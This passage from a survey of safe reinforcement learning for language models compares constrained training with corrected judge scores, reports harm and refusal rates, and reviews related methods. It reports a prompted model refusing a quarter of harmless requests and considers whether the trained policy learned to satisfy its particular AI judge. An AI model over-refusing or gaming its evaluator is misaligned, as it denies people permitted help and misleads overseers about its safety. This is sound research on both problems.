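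Han's remedy is to label a few hundred training answers and use the labels to correct the scores that enter the penalty and the multiplier. The base reward still uses the original scores, which distinguish more finely between answers. In the table, results for the trained versions are averages over three seeds. The second column covers 1,037 adversarial prompts, and the third covers HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images. The last column covers 100 harmless requests that look risky.

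| Version | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, HADES | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, original scores | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Safety instruction, no training | 5.0% | 12.4% | 25% |

The last row shows why harm rates should be reported with refusal rates. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm about as much as the best training method, but the model then refused a quarter of the harmless requests. The model trained with limits refused more harmless requests than the one trained without them, but still far fewer than allowed.

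The same AI judge supplied the labels for the correction and the harm rates in the table, so the policy could have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Two checks make this less likely. In a variant of the method, a correction based on another model's labels gave nearly the same harm rate (6.6 against 6.1 per cent). A human annotator who reviewed 200 answers also found less harm with the correction than without it.

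Han also cites Safe RLHF-V (2025), which extends the original method to images with a cost model trained on human preferences about image-and-text answers. Other successors avoid reinforcement learning. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

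### Risk measures without a cost signal

Some methods for language models use risk measures but have no separate signal for harm. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on problems with answers that a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It adds up the rewards over bundles of questions and gives extra weight to the bundles with the lowest totals. "Risk" here means failing hard problems, and the aim is better reasoning and more exploration.

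*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Ra-DPO, a method that treats drift from the original model as the risk. Ra-DPO learns directly from preference pairs and limits drift by applying a risk measure, such as CVaR, at every token. It defines a risk-aware advantage, but derives it from the preference reward. Staying close to the original model doesn't make the new model safe if the original gives harmful answers.
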